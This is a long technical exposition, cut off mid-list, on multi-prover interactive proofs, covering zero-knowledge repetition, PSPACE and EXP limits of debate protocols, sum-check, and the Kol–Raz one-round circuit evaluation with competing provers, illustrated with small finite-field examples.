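These proofs work with a verifier that computes its requests from the locked boxes with a hash function instead of tossing coins. With the right function, no efficient prover can convince it of a false claim. The record of the conversation is then a proof that the verifier can show to other people, which is what Blum's title promised to prevent. A simulator that could produce such records would succeed for true claims and fail for false ones, so it would be a fast test for Hamiltonian cycles, and hardly anyone believes such a test exists.

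Feige and colleagues avoided both problems by combining parallel and serial repetition. Each message contains log₂ n locked graphs, and the verifier repeats this n times in series. A liar passes one round with probability 1/n. With n − 1 liars, the probability that at least one of them passes is at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At least one liar must pass in every round for the liars to succeed, so their chance shrinks exponentially with n. The simulator guesses only log₂ n coin tosses at a time, which takes about n attempts per round and n² in total.

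For 128 provers, of whom 127 are liars, the three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Probability that a false claim passes | Average number of simulator attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: 128 rounds with one graph each | Almost 1 | 256 |
| Parallel: one round with 128 graphs | Below 10⁻³⁶ | About 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Mixed: 128 rounds with 7 graphs each | About 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | About 16,000 |

If every round contains a good message, the verifier concludes that the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. If some round contains none, it concludes that there is no cycle, because an honest prover would have sent a good message in that round if there were one.

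### Playing the hyper-game in encrypted form

To extend zero knowledge from NP to PSPACE, the provers play the hyper-game with every position encrypted. They have unlimited computing power, so they break the encryption of the matrix, choose their hyper-moves, and encrypt the results. The verifier can't read the rows it receives, but it can still build the next matrix because it only has to stack them. The timing of the honest prover's moves also reveals nothing extra. Domination alternates, so the honest prover moves exactly when it is the winner's turn, and the verifier will learn who wins anyway.

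At the end, the verifier holds a long encrypted record of the hyper-game and needs to find out whether White won. This question is in NP, because the decrypted moves and the keys that open them would form a certificate of polynomial length. The verifier translates it into a question about whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle and has the provers answer with the mixed version of Blum's proof, which lets it learn who won without seeing any of the moves.

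Theorem 3 states that a verifier can test every claim in PSPACE this way in all variants of the model, provided that secure encryption functions exist. Goldreich and colleagues made the same assumption in their earlier proof for NP. Feige and colleagues gave only an outline of their own proof and left out details such as how the verifier should handle an encrypted move that turns out to be illegal. Counting such a move as a loss for the side that made it would fit the domination argument, since an illegal move could then never rescue a lost position.

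The method works for any protocol in which the verifier only passes messages back and forth. If the verifier's next step depends on what the messages say and on its own coin tosses, it cannot choose that step when the messages are encrypted. Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues got around this restriction for single-prover proofs in *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge*, showing that, assuming secure encryption, every problem with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one. Shamir then showed that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, so under the same assumption a single untrusted prover can prove everything in Theorem 3 while revealing only that it is true.

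## Why these protocols reach polynomial space and where they stop

With the hyper-game, a verifier that tosses no coins can decide every problem in PSPACE, even if all provers but one lie. Theorem 2 of Feige and colleagues shows that in the broadcast model, a polynomial-time verifier can decide no problem outside PSPACE if the liar sees the honest prover's message in every round before choosing its own. This holds even when the verifier faces only one liar and tosses its coins in secret.

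The proof describes an algorithm that finds the right answer without any provers, using only polynomial memory. Any problem the verifier can decide with the provers' help is therefore in PSPACE.

### Searching through every possible conversation

Suppose the verifier stops after at most p steps, where p is polynomial in the input length. It can then toss at most p coins and exchange at most p messages with each prover, none longer than p bits. The yes-prover argues that the answer is yes, and the no-prover argues that it is no.

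All possible conversations form a tree in which the yes-prover, the no-prover and the verifier take turns. Each branch below a node stands for one message that the party could send at that point. Nonsense messages count too, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can't judge which messages of an all-powerful prover make sense. A path from the root to a leaf is one complete conversation of up to 3p messages. The algorithm gives every node a number, starting from the leaves:

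- **Leaf:** how many of the 2ᵖ possible coin strings would make the verifier send exactly the messages on this path and then answer yes.
- **Yes-prover's node:** the largest number among the nodes directly below.
- **No-prover's node:** the smallest number among them.
- **Verifier's node:** their sum.

The right answer is yes exactly when the number at the root is above 2ᵖ⁻¹, which is half of all coin strings.

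The sums account for the secret coins. Each coin string determines the verifier's next message, so each string belongs to exactly one branch. The provers see only the message, so they must choose one reply for all the coin strings that could have produced it. The algorithm enforces this restriction by taking the maximum or minimum once per message, not once per coin string.

Suppose, for example, that the verifier tosses two coins, announces the first and keeps the second secret. The yes-prover then sends one bit, the no-prover sends another, and the verifier decides. Each announcement leaves two possible coin strings, so every leaf has a number from 0 to 2:

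| First coin | Yes-prover's bit | Leaf if the no-prover sends 0 | Leaf if the no-prover sends 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The yes-prover does best by sending 1 in both cases, which gives 2 after heads and 1 after tails. The root gets 2 + 1 = 3, which is more than half of the four coin strings, so the right answer is yes.

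The threshold works because the yes-prover always speaks before the no-prover in the tree. If the right answer is yes, the honest prover therefore speaks first and the liar second, as the theorem assumes. The protocol guarantees the honest prover a strategy that convinces the verifier with high probability, whatever the liar does. The best strategy in the tree is at least as good, so the root's number is above one half.

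If the right answer is no, the honest prover speaks second, after seeing the liar's message. It can ignore that message, and the protocol guarantees success even when the honest prover hasn't seen it, so fewer than half of the coin strings lead to a yes.

The tree is too large to store. With p = 100 and messages of 100 bits, every node has 2¹⁰⁰ branches and there are 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves. But the algorithm can follow one path at a time, finish a branch, keep its number and reuse the memory for the next. For each of the 300 nodes on the current path, it needs to remember only which message it has reached and the best number or the sum so far. That takes about 200 bits per node, or less than 8 kilobytes in total. At a leaf, it tries the coin strings one after another, reusing the same memory. In general it needs memory proportional to p², so the problem is in PSPACE, however long the search takes.

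*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes other changes to the rules of a fully public game that also leave the limit at PSPACE. In one variant, one of the two players makes only random moves. In another, the players encode their moves so that the verifier can find the winner by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, chosen with a number of coin tosses proportional to log n.

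### What the last word is worth

Theorem 2 depends on the liar being able to speak last. Feige and colleagues point out that if the verifier knows the honest prover always speaks after the liar, it can decide any problem at all by taking the exclusive-or of their two messages. For single bits, the exclusive-or is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

Let 0 stand for no and 1 for yes. The honest prover waits for the liar's bit, then copies it if the right answer is no or sends the opposite bit if the right answer is yes. For example, if the liar sends 1 and the right answer is no, the honest prover also sends 1, and the verifier gets 0. The liar can't prevent this, because the honest prover can adjust to either bit. The verifier needs no coins and doesn't need to know who sent which bit. If the honest prover knows whether a given computer program will ever stop, the verifier could find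 out this way too, even though no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

A liar who speaks last can use the same trick to make the verifier wrong every time. If neither prover sees the other's bit in advance, a liar can still make the verifier wrong half the time by choosing its bit with a coin toss.

The algorithm from the proof fails here because choosing which prover to put last in the tree requires knowing which one is honest, and that is the same as knowing the answer. If the no-prover goes last, it can always copy the yes-prover's bit, so the root's number is 0, while putting the yes-prover last makes the verifier always end with yes. Neither result depends on the input. For the same reason, a verifier can't let the honest prover go last in practice unless something outside the protocol fixes the order.

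A fixed order can also help if the provers answer in private. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995) proved in *Alternation in Interaction* that a single round covers all of NEXP when one prover knows how the other will answer every possible question, but not which question the verifier has actually asked.

The protocol starts from a multi-prover proof in which the verifier asks two cooperating provers one question each. The Democrat claims that two such provers could convince the verifier, and commits in advance to what each would say. The verifier draws a pair of questions, asks the Democrat one of them at random, and asks the Republican how the Democrat would answer both. If the claim is true, the Republican has to misreport at least one answer to dispute the claim, and the verifier catches this with probability at least 1/2. If the claim is false, the Republican reports both answers truthfully,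 and those answers usually fail to convince the verifier. Asking about many pairs at once reduces the error.

The stolen book helps the Republican much less if the Democrat may toss coins before answering, because the Republican then knows only the probabilities of the answers. For a scaled-down version with very few coins and short answers, Kiwi and colleagues showed that randomizing the Democrat's answers reduces the class from NP to P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.

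### Questions asked in private

Theorem 2 also does not cover addressable provers, whom the verifier can question separately. The tree lets a prover's reply depend on everything said so far, but a prover questioned privately can base its reply only on its own exchange with the verifier.

Suppose the verifier tosses a coin, tells the no-prover the result and asks the yes-prover to guess it. In the tree, the yes-prover's node lies below the message that reveals the result, so the maximum picks the right guess in every branch and the yes-prover always wins. A real yes-prover, who hasn't heard the result, wins half the time. To get this right, the algorithm would have to give the yes-prover the same answer in all branches that the yes-prover can't tell apart. It could then no longer finish one branch and discard it before starting the next.

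Feige and colleagues therefore left open whether a polynomial-time verifier could decide any problem not known to be in PSPACE. They suggested looking for such a problem in the setting where the provers are addressable and the verifier's coins are secret. In 1997 Feige and Kilian showed that a verifier in this setting can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round, and every problem in EXP with polynomially many rounds. Earlier work had shown that it cannot decide any problem outside EXP.

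That upper bound comes from game theory. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds the best strategy in a two-player game with hidden information, in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A polynomial-time verifier produces a tree of at most exponential size, so the algorithm takes at most exponential time. It requires both players to remember everything they have seen and done. A team whose members can't talk to each other behaves like a single player who forgets, so the bound no longer applies when such teams replace the two players. According to Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, a verifier with two such teams can decide at least everything that an exponential-time algorithm could decide with instant answers to NP questions.

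Little was known about protocols with more than one round but fewer than polynomially many. Protocols with a fixed number of turns, three or more, could have given PSPACE, EXP or something in between, and Gutoski still listed the question as open in 2010.

Hiding messages doesn't always enlarge the class of languages that debates can decide. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), Demirci and Say consider debates in which the no-prover may keep some or all of its messages secret from the yes-prover, while the verifier only listens. If the verifier runs in polynomial time and tosses no coins, the class is PSPACE however much the no-prover hides. This follows from earlier work by Reif.

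### Verifiers with almost no memory

*Multi-oracle interactive protocols with constant space verifiers* (Shamir and Feige, 1992) limits the verifier's memory instead of its time. If one of several provers is honest, a verifier with memory logarithmic in the input length can still decide in polynomial time every problem in PSPACE. Without a time limit, it can decide every problem solvable within a number of steps given by a fixed-height tower of exponents, such as 2ⁿ or 2^(2ⁿ), and some problems that need more steps than any such tower.

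The announced result for a verifier whose memory stays constant, however long the input, concerns the multi-prover model, in which the provers cooperate. Such a verifier can recognise any recursively enumerable set if the protocol may run forever. A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members one by one, and the set of all programs that eventually stop is an example. Lipton (1989) showed in *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* that a single prover is enough if the verifier may run forever on a false claim. If the verifier has to reject false claims, two cooperating provers let it decide exactly the problems that some algorithm can decide, according to Condon in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*.

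Secret coins are much more useful to a verifier with so little memory than to one with polynomial time and memory. Without coins and with all messages public, the low-memory verifier can decide only the regular languages, which are simple patterns such as "the number of ones is even". Demirci and Say showed that with a constant number of secret coins it can decide every problem in P. The provers debate the run of a machine that reads the input at several places at once. The yes-prover has to report what the machine reads at every place, and the verifier secretly picks one place to follow because it can't follow them all. To defend a false claim, the yes-prover has to misreport at least one reading, and the verifier has a fixed chance of catching the lie.

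An uncaught lie could still keep such a verifier in an endless simulation. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, solves this by letting the no-prover give up a round after the verifier misses a false report. The verifier then starts a new round and picks a place again. If the machine reads at four places, 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses keep the total probability of a wrong answer or an endless run below 1% for inputs of any length.

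If the yes-prover sees none of the no-prover's messages, the class of problems these verifiers can decide grows from P to PSPACE. If the no-prover can choose which messages to hide, the class grows to EXP. EXP is provably larger than P, so secrecy certainly adds power here. For polynomial-time verifiers, secrecy adds power only if EXP is larger than PSPACE, which is believed but unproven.

### More rounds, more privacy or more provers

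For a polynomial-time verifier, both privacy and additional rounds extend what it can decide, if the usual beliefs about complexity classes are right. In a public debate with a fixed number k of statements, the class is the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Kiwi and colleagues showed that this holds even if the verifier reads only a constant number of bits. The four cases are:

| | Fixed number of rounds | Polynomially many rounds |
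|---|---|---|
| All provers hear everything | One level of the polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE |
| The verifier questions each prover in private | PSPACE for one round | EXP |

A single private round therefore achieves as much as a long public debate, and the one-round protocols for evaluating circuits make use of this.

Once at least half of the provers may lie, a vote no longer works, but the number of liars doesn't affect which problems the verifier can decide. In the broadcast model of Theorem 2, the limit is PSPACE whether one of two provers lies or 99 of 100 do. A noisier line doesn't change the limit either. If the share of right answers falls from 10% to 1%, the verifier has to ask each question about 2,100 times instead of 200 to be equally safe, but it can decide the same problems.

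## Turning the value of a circuit into claims about polynomials

In the PSPACE protocols, the honest prover may need exponential time. Kol and Raz start instead from a computation that a real machine can carry out, written as a layered circuit. Layer 0 holds the single output gate, and layer d holds the input x. Each gate in layer i takes two bits from layer i + 1 and returns one bit.

The verifier knows the circuit but not its input x, which both provers know. One prover claims that the output is 0, the other claims that it is 1, and one of them is honest. The low-degree extension of x is a polynomial that encodes the whole input. The verifier may read one value that depends on x, which is the value of this polynomial at a single random point.

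If a single prover falsely claims that the output is 0, the verifier could ask for the two values that feed the output gate, then the four values that feed those, and so on down to the input. This exposes the lie, but the number of questions can double with each layer. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, considers a shortcut in which the verifier picks one of the two inputs at random at each layer and follows only that one. If the prover lies about only one value per layer, the verifier picks the false one with probability 1/2 at each step. With 20 layers, it catches the liar about once in a million attempts.

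An honest second prover could point to the false value each time, much as in cross-examination. But this would still take about one round per layer and end at a particular bit of x, which Kol and Raz's verifier can't read. The protocols in this section and the next encode each layer so that one false value changes almost the entire encoding. A check at a random place then finds the lie nearly every time.

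### Low-degree extensions

The encoding uses a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0). The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. In the field with 17 elements, 9 + 10 = 2 and 1 − 5 = 13.

Suppose a layer has two gates, with value 1 at position 0 and value 0 at position 1. Modulo 17, the only polynomial of degree at most 1 that takes these values is 1 − z, which is the layer's low-degree extension. It also has values where there is no gate, such as 13 at z = 5. If the second gate had the value 1 instead, the extension would be the constant 1. Changing one of the two gate values therefore changes the extension at 16 of the 17 points.

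Every check in this section relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most D, agree at no more than D points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D, so it has at most D roots.

With one variable, a table of a billion values would need a polynomial of degree up to a billion. Kol and Raz keep the degree low by giving each gate m coordinates, each between 0 and h − 1. They set h to log₂ s, rounded up, and choose the smallest m for which hᵐ is at least s. For s = 2³⁰, or about a billion, h is 30 and m is 7. The extension then has seven variables and degree at most 29 in each, so its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term, is at most 7 · 29 = 203.

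The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends the fact about roots to several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Kol and Raz use a field with at least 12mh³ elements, which is about 2.3 million here. So even if two versions of a layer differ in only one gate out of a billion, their extensions agree at fewer than one point in 10,000.

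Every value of an extension is also a weighted sum of the table's entries. For two entries a and b, the extension is

(1 − z)·a + z·b,

and the weights depend only on z. A verifier that has x can therefore compute any point of its extension directly, in time that is nearly linear in the length of x. The same formula helps when two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the input and act together as the verifier. If Alice has a and Bob has b, Bob sends her the number z·b and she adds her own part. However long their halves are, one field element is enough. Kol and Raz credit this observation to Aaronson and Wigderson, and it is one reason to study a verifier that doesn't know x.

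### From one layer to the next

For values of 0 and 1, "a and b" is the product ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. Kol and Raz want every term to be a product of exactly two gate values. They fill up each layer with extra gates that always return 1 and use one of these, w\*, to complete the shorter terms. Let Vᵢ(w) be the value of gate w in layer i. If gate p in layer i is an OR gate with inputs from gates w₀ and w₁, then

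Vᵢ(p) = Vᵢ₊₁(w₀)·Vᵢ₊₁(w\*) + Vᵢ₊₁(w₁)·Vᵢ₊₁(w\*) − Vᵢ₊₁(w₀)·Vᵢ₊₁(w₁).

A layer's extension is a weighted sum of its gate values, and each gate value is a sum of such products. Suppose a layer has an OR gate at position 0 and an AND gate at position 1, both with inputs a and b, and let e be the value of the constant gate, which is always 1. The extension of this layer is

(1 − z)(ae + be − ab) + z·ab = (1 − z)·ae + (1 − z)·be + (2z − 1)·ab.

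For a = 1 and b = 0, this gives 1 − z, the polynomial from the first example. In general, writing Ṽᵢ for the extension of layer i,

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ β(z, w₀, w₁) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₁),

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates in layer i + 1. The weights β depend on z and on the wiring but not on x, so the verifier can work them out without a prover.

A claim about one value of Ṽᵢ is therefore a claim about a sum over the next layer. In the example with h = 30 and m = 7, the sum has more than 10²⁰ terms. Most of the weights are zero, but the verifier doesn't know the gate values that go with the nonzero ones.

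### Checking a sum without adding it up

Sum-check lets a prover convince the verifier of the value of such a sum. It comes from a paper that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan sent out in December 1989.

A small example is the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ over the field with 17 elements. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so they sum to 4, but a lying prover claims that the sum is 5.

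1. The verifier asks for the sum over x₂ alone, as a polynomial in x₁. The true answer is f(x₁, 0) + f(x₁, 1) = 4x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would contradict the claim, so the liar has to send something else. It sends 5x₁.
2. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 1 and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Both checks succeed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and sends it to the prover. At x₁ = 3 the liar's polynomial gives 15, while the true one gives 12. The liar now has to defend the claim that f(3, 0) + f(3, 1) is 15.
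3. The verifier asks for f(3, x₂) as a polynomial in x₂. The true answer is 3 + 6x₂, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 12. The liar sends 3 + 9x₂, with values that add up to 15.
4. The verifier checks this polynomial in the same way and picks another random number, say 5. The liar's polynomial gives 3 + 45 = 48, which is 14 in this field. The verifier computes f(3, 5) itself, gets 33, which is 16, and rejects.

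The liar would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked x₁ = 0, where the lines 5x₁ and 4x₁ meet. The next claim would then have been true, and the liar could have answered honestly from then on. It has a similar chance in the second round. Each chance is at most 1 in 17, so the liar succeeds with probability at most 33/289, or about 11%. In general, for k variables and degree at most D in each, this probability is at most kD/|F|, which the verifier can make as small as it likes by using a larger field.

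The verifier must check the degree because a polynomial of degree 16 can take any chosen value at each of the 17 points. Without the check, the liar could send a polynomial that equals 5 at x₁ = 1 and agrees with 4x₁ everywhere else. The two values would add up to 5 as required, and the verifier could catch the lie only if it picked 1, so the liar would succeed at least 16 times out of 17.

The verifier needed only a bound on the degree of f until the last step, when it needed one value of f. It can therefore start a sum-check on a polynomial it can't evaluate, as long as it can obtain or check that value later.

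### One prover, layer by layer

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper from 2008, use sum-check to verify an entire circuit with a single prover. The prover's claim about the output is a claim about one value of Ṽ₀. For each layer, the two parties then turn a claim that Ṽᵢ(z) = r into a claim about one value of Ṽᵢ₊₁:

1. They run sum-check on the layer formula. To make it a polynomial over the whole field, they replace the gate values and the weights with low-degree extensions.
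2. At the end, the verifier has two random points, w₀ and w₁, and needs Ṽᵢ₊₁ at both. The prover states the two values, and the verifier checks that they fit the result of the sum-check.
3. The prover and the verifier combine the two claims into one.

Without the third step, the number of claims would double with each layer, as it does when the verifier asks about every gate. To combine two claims, the verifier draws the line through w₀ and w₁. On this line, the extension with many variables becomes a polynomial in one variable t, which the prover sends. The verifier checks that the polynomial's degree is low enough and that it gives the two stated values at t = 0 and t = 1. It then picks a random t and keeps only the claim about that point.

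Suppose the next layer has the extension 1 − z from before, and the two points are 3 and 5. The true values are 15 and 13, but the prover claims 15 and 14. The line through the points is 3 + 2t, and the true polynomial along it is 15 − 2t. To match its claims, the prover has to send 15 − t, the only polynomial of degree at most 1 that gives 15 and 14. If the verifier picks t = 4, the new point is 11, where the prover's polynomial gives 11 but the true value is 7. The two polynomials agree only at t = 0, so a false claim about either point almost always leads to a false claim about the new one.

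After d layers, the remaining claim is about the value of the extension of x at a single random point. The verifier reads or computes that value and compares it with the claimed one. In the example, if the next layer is the input, the verifier finds 7 instead of 11 and rejects. This is why Kol and Raz's verifier needs the extension of x at only one random point.

A lying prover therefore needs to be lucky in at least one layer, either in the sum-check or on the line. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the probability of this by 7mdδ/|F|, where δ limits the degree in each variable of the polynomials that describe the wiring. The bound grows with the number of layers, so deeper circuits need larger fields. It holds without cryptography, however much computing power the liar has.

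An honest prover needs only time polynomial in the size of the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues call such provers muggles, after the people without magic in Harry Potter, to contrast them with Merlin. The earlier protocols of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression, and their honest provers needed more than polynomial time even for problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Working on one layer at a time avoids this extra work. It also saves the verifier memory, because between layers it stores only the current layer's number, the current point and the claimed value.

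The protocol takes about d rounds and d bits, each multiplied by a power of log s. For example, suppose a circuit has a billion wires and 100 layers, with the coordinates chosen as above (h = 30 and m = 7) and a field of 2³¹ − 1 elements. Each layer takes 14 rounds of sum-check, one for each coordinate of w₀ and w₁, and one more round for the line. The 100 layers together take 1,500 rounds and about 400 kilobytes, with an error probability below 1 in 20,000. Listing the values of all the gates, about half a billion, would take more than 60 megabytes.

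The communication is modest, but 1,500 rounds can be slow. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the waiting alone takes 75 seconds. The verifier can't avoid this by sending all its random numbers to the prover at once. In the sum-check example, a liar who knew in advance that the first number would be 3 could send 4 + 14x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, which is 5 in this field, as the false claim requires. At x₁ = 3 it gives 46, which is 12, the true value. The liar could then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

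A lone prover has to commit to each polynomial before it learns the next random number. With two provers, the verifier can ask all its questions in one round, because it can hide from each prover the random numbers that would help that prover lie.

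## Evaluating a circuit in one round with two competing provers

To run sum-check in one round, the verifier has to hide each test point from the prover it is testing. Feige and Kilian did this with two provers in their 1997 one-round protocol for PSPACE. Kol and Raz combined this method with the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to evaluate a circuit in one round.

### Hiding a test point on a curve

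The verifier sends curves to one prover and lines to the other. Each curve or line assigns a point to every field element t. Each line starts at a point on one of the curves, and only the verifier knows where on the curve that point lies.

An example is the sum from the last section, where the polynomial is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ over the field with 17 elements. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the sum over x₂ alone is 4x₁. The line prover honestly claims the total is 4, and the curve prover falsely claims it is 5.

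1. The verifier picks a random curve that is at 0 for t = 0 and at 1 for t = 1, say 2t² − t. It asks the curve prover for the value of the partial sum 4x₁ at every point of this curve, as a polynomial in t. The true answer is 4(2t² − t), or 8t² + 13t in this field. Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 4.
2. The verifier secretly picks another place on the curve, say t = 3, where the curve is at 15. It sends the line prover a line that starts at 15 and has a random slope, say 15 + t, and asks for the partial sum along this line. The true answer is 4(15 + t), or 9 + 4t.
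3. The verifier compares the curve prover's polynomial at t = 3 with the line prover's at t = 0. Both are values of the partial sum at the point 15, so both should be 9.

The curve prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. If it sends 5(2t² − t), the verifier gets 7 at t = 3 and finds the mismatch. A false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than two points, and the verifier picks t from 15 values, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/15.

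The verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone which prover is wrong, so it first has to check the line prover's polynomial at another secret place, say t = 5, where the line reaches the point 3. The line prover's polynomial gives 12 there, which should equal f(3, 0) + f(3, 1). The verifier can compute that sum itself in this small example, but in the full protocol it reads the sum off the curve prover's polynomial for the next variable, which it has already checked. The provers thus take turns supplying the values that the verifier uses to check the other.

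### The questions and the replies

In the last section, the value Ṽᵢ(z) of a layer's extension was a sum over all pairs of gates w₀ and w₁ in the next layer. Each gate has m coordinates, so the sum runs over 2m variables, each from 0 to h − 1. Let Φₖ(z, x₁, …, xₖ) be the partial sum with the first k variables fixed at x₁, …, xₖ. Φ₀(z) is the whole sum, Ṽᵢ(z). Φ₂ₘ has no variables left to sum over, so it is a single product of Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₀), Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₁) and a known weight.

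The verifier prepares its questions as one long chain from the output to the input. It starts with z₀, the position of the output gate. For each layer i it then does the following:

1. For each k from 1 to 2m, it takes the point aₖ₋₁ from the previous step, which has k − 1 coordinates (none at the start). It draws a random curve Cₖ that passes through (aₖ₋₁, 0), (aₖ₋₁, 1), …, (aₖ₋₁, h − 1) at t = 0, 1, …, h − 1.
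2. It secretly picks another place γₖ on that curve and draws a line Dₖ that starts there and runs in a random direction. It then secretly picks a place δₖ on the line, other than its start. The point at δₖ is aₖ.
3. The last point, a₂ₘ, consists of two points w₀ and w₁ for the next layer. The verifier draws a curve Zᵢ₊₁ that passes through w₀ at 0, through w₁ at 1 and through a random point at 2. It secretly picks a further place ζᵢ₊₁ on this curve, and the point there is zᵢ₊₁.

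Goldwasser and colleagues joined w₀ and w₁ with a straight line. That would be insecure here because the line prover receives both D₂ₘ and zᵢ₊₁. It could work out the secret δ₂ₘ by looking for the place on D₂ₘ where w₀ and w₁ are in line with zᵢ₊₁. The random third point prevents this by making zᵢ₊₁ equally likely to be any point, whatever w₀ and w₁ are.

The verifier sends out the whole chain in one go, divided as follows:

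| | Curve prover | Line prover |
|---|---|---|
| Question about layer i | The curve Zᵢ | The point zᵢ, which lies on Zᵢ |
| Question about step k | The curve Cₖ | The line Dₖ, which starts on Cₖ |
| Reply about layer i | Uᵢ(r) = Ṽᵢ(Zᵢ(r)) | None |
| Reply about step k | Tₖ(r, t) = Φₖ(Zᵢ(r), Cₖ(t)) | Qₖ(t) = Φₖ(zᵢ, Dₖ(t)) |

The line prover also replies for k = 0, where Q₀ should be the constant Ṽᵢ(zᵢ). Tₖ has two variables because the curve prover doesn't know which point on Zᵢ is zᵢ, so it has to answer for every point.

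The questions depend only on the verifier's coin flips, not on the input x or on any reply, so the verifier can prepare them before the input exists. It doesn't need to know which prover will argue for which output, because each prover includes its claimed output in its reply.

### Checking from the input up to the output

The verifier reads the extension of x once, at the point z_d. It then works through the layers in the opposite direction, from the input to the output. For layer i, it already has a value for Ṽᵢ₊₁(zᵢ₊₁) and makes these checks:

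1. It compares Uᵢ₊₁(ζᵢ₊₁) with that value. This tests the curve prover.
2. It takes Uᵢ₊₁(0) and Uᵢ₊₁(1) as the values at w₀ and w₁, multiplies them by the weight, and compares the product with Q₂ₘ(δ₂ₘ). This tests the line prover.
3. For k = 2m, it compares Tₖ(ζᵢ, γₖ) with Qₖ(0), which tests the curve prover. It then compares Qₖ₋₁(δₖ₋₁) with the sum Tₖ(ζᵢ, 0) + … + Tₖ(ζᵢ, h − 1), which tests the line prover. It repeats both comparisons for k = 2m − 1 and so on down to k = 1.
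4. The last polynomial, Q₀, gives the value of Ṽᵢ(zᵢ), with which the verifier starts on the next layer.

The verifier stops at the first failed check and accepts the output claimed by the prover who did *not* send the polynomial being tested. If every check succeeds, the verifier obtains a value for Ṽ₀(z₀), which is the circuit's output, so a prover who claims the wrong output loses even if it sends only correct polynomials.

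With two competing provers, the verifier starts from a value of the input's extension that it knows is correct, whereas with a single prover it starts from a claimed output that may be false. As long as all the polynomials so far are correct, the verifier therefore tests the next one against a correct value.

Suppose the curve prover sends a wrong Uᵢ₊₁ that happens to pass the check at ζᵢ₊₁. The verifier then computes a wrong product from it, finds that the product doesn't match the honest line prover's correct polynomial, and decides in favor of the curve prover. The liar needs to be lucky only once, so the proof has to show that its first false polynomial almost always fails the check.

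### Why the first false polynomial almost always fails

Suppose the first wrong polynomial comes from the curve prover. It agrees with the correct one at only a small fraction of points, and the liar succeeds only if the verifier's secret point is one of them. So it is enough to show that the secret point is still random from the liar's perspective.

The line prover's line starts at γₖ on Cₖ. The curve prover sees Cₖ but not the line. The later curves it sees depend on the line only through the single point aₖ. Because the line runs in a random direction, aₖ is equally likely to be any point, wherever the line starts, so the later curves contain no information about γₖ.

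By the same reasoning, the line prover learns nothing about δₖ. The next curve, Cₖ₊₁, depends on aₖ, but the verifier chooses it so that at each place outside 0 to h − 1, it is equally likely to be at any point. The line prover's next line starts at one of these outside places.

This isn't yet enough, because the proof deals with the special case where the polynomial is the *first* wrong one. Whether it is the first also depends on the replies of the other prover, who has different information. Learning that everything before it was correct might therefore reveal something about the secret place.

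Kol and Raz rule this out using the assumption that at least one prover is honest. If the curve prover has sent a wrong polynomial, the line prover is honest, so all its polynomials are correct, whatever questions it received. The position of the first wrong polynomial then depends only on the curve prover's questions and coins. The secret place is independent of both, so it stays random even in this special case.

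Two dishonest provers could break this step without communicating during the protocol. They agree beforehand on a layer i between the output and the input. The curve prover adds the first coordinate of Zᵢ(r) to the correct Uᵢ(r), so the result is wrong except where that coordinate is 0. The line prover, who knows zᵢ, sends a wrong polynomial in an earlier check unless the first coordinate of zᵢ is 0. So whenever Uᵢ is the first wrong polynomial, the verifier will test it at a point where its value is correct.

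The assumption also justifies two simpler steps: accepting an answer when both provers agree on it, and believing the other prover when one fails a check. But it affects the probabilities only in this argument.

### Why the errors don't add up

Let ε be the largest probability that a first wrong polynomial passes its test. The verifier can end with the wrong output only if this happens. For each polynomial F, let p(F) be the probability that F is the first wrong one. The total error is then at most

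Σ p(F) · ε ≤ ε,

because no more than one polynomial can be the first, so the probabilities p(F) add up to at most 1.

Each layer has 4m + 2 checks, so 100 layers with m = 5 have 2,200 checks. The verifier doesn't have to allow for an error in each of them, because the lying prover must choose where to tell its first lie and gets no second try if that lie fails. Otherwise, a bound of 1/20 per check would add up to 110, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

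In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, a single prover gets a new chance to cheat undetected in every layer of the circuit, so the field size has to grow with the depth d, whereas the field size in the two-prover protocol depends only on the circuit size s.

### A circuit with a million wires

For s = 2²⁰, or about a million, the parameters are as follows:

- h = log₂ s = 20.
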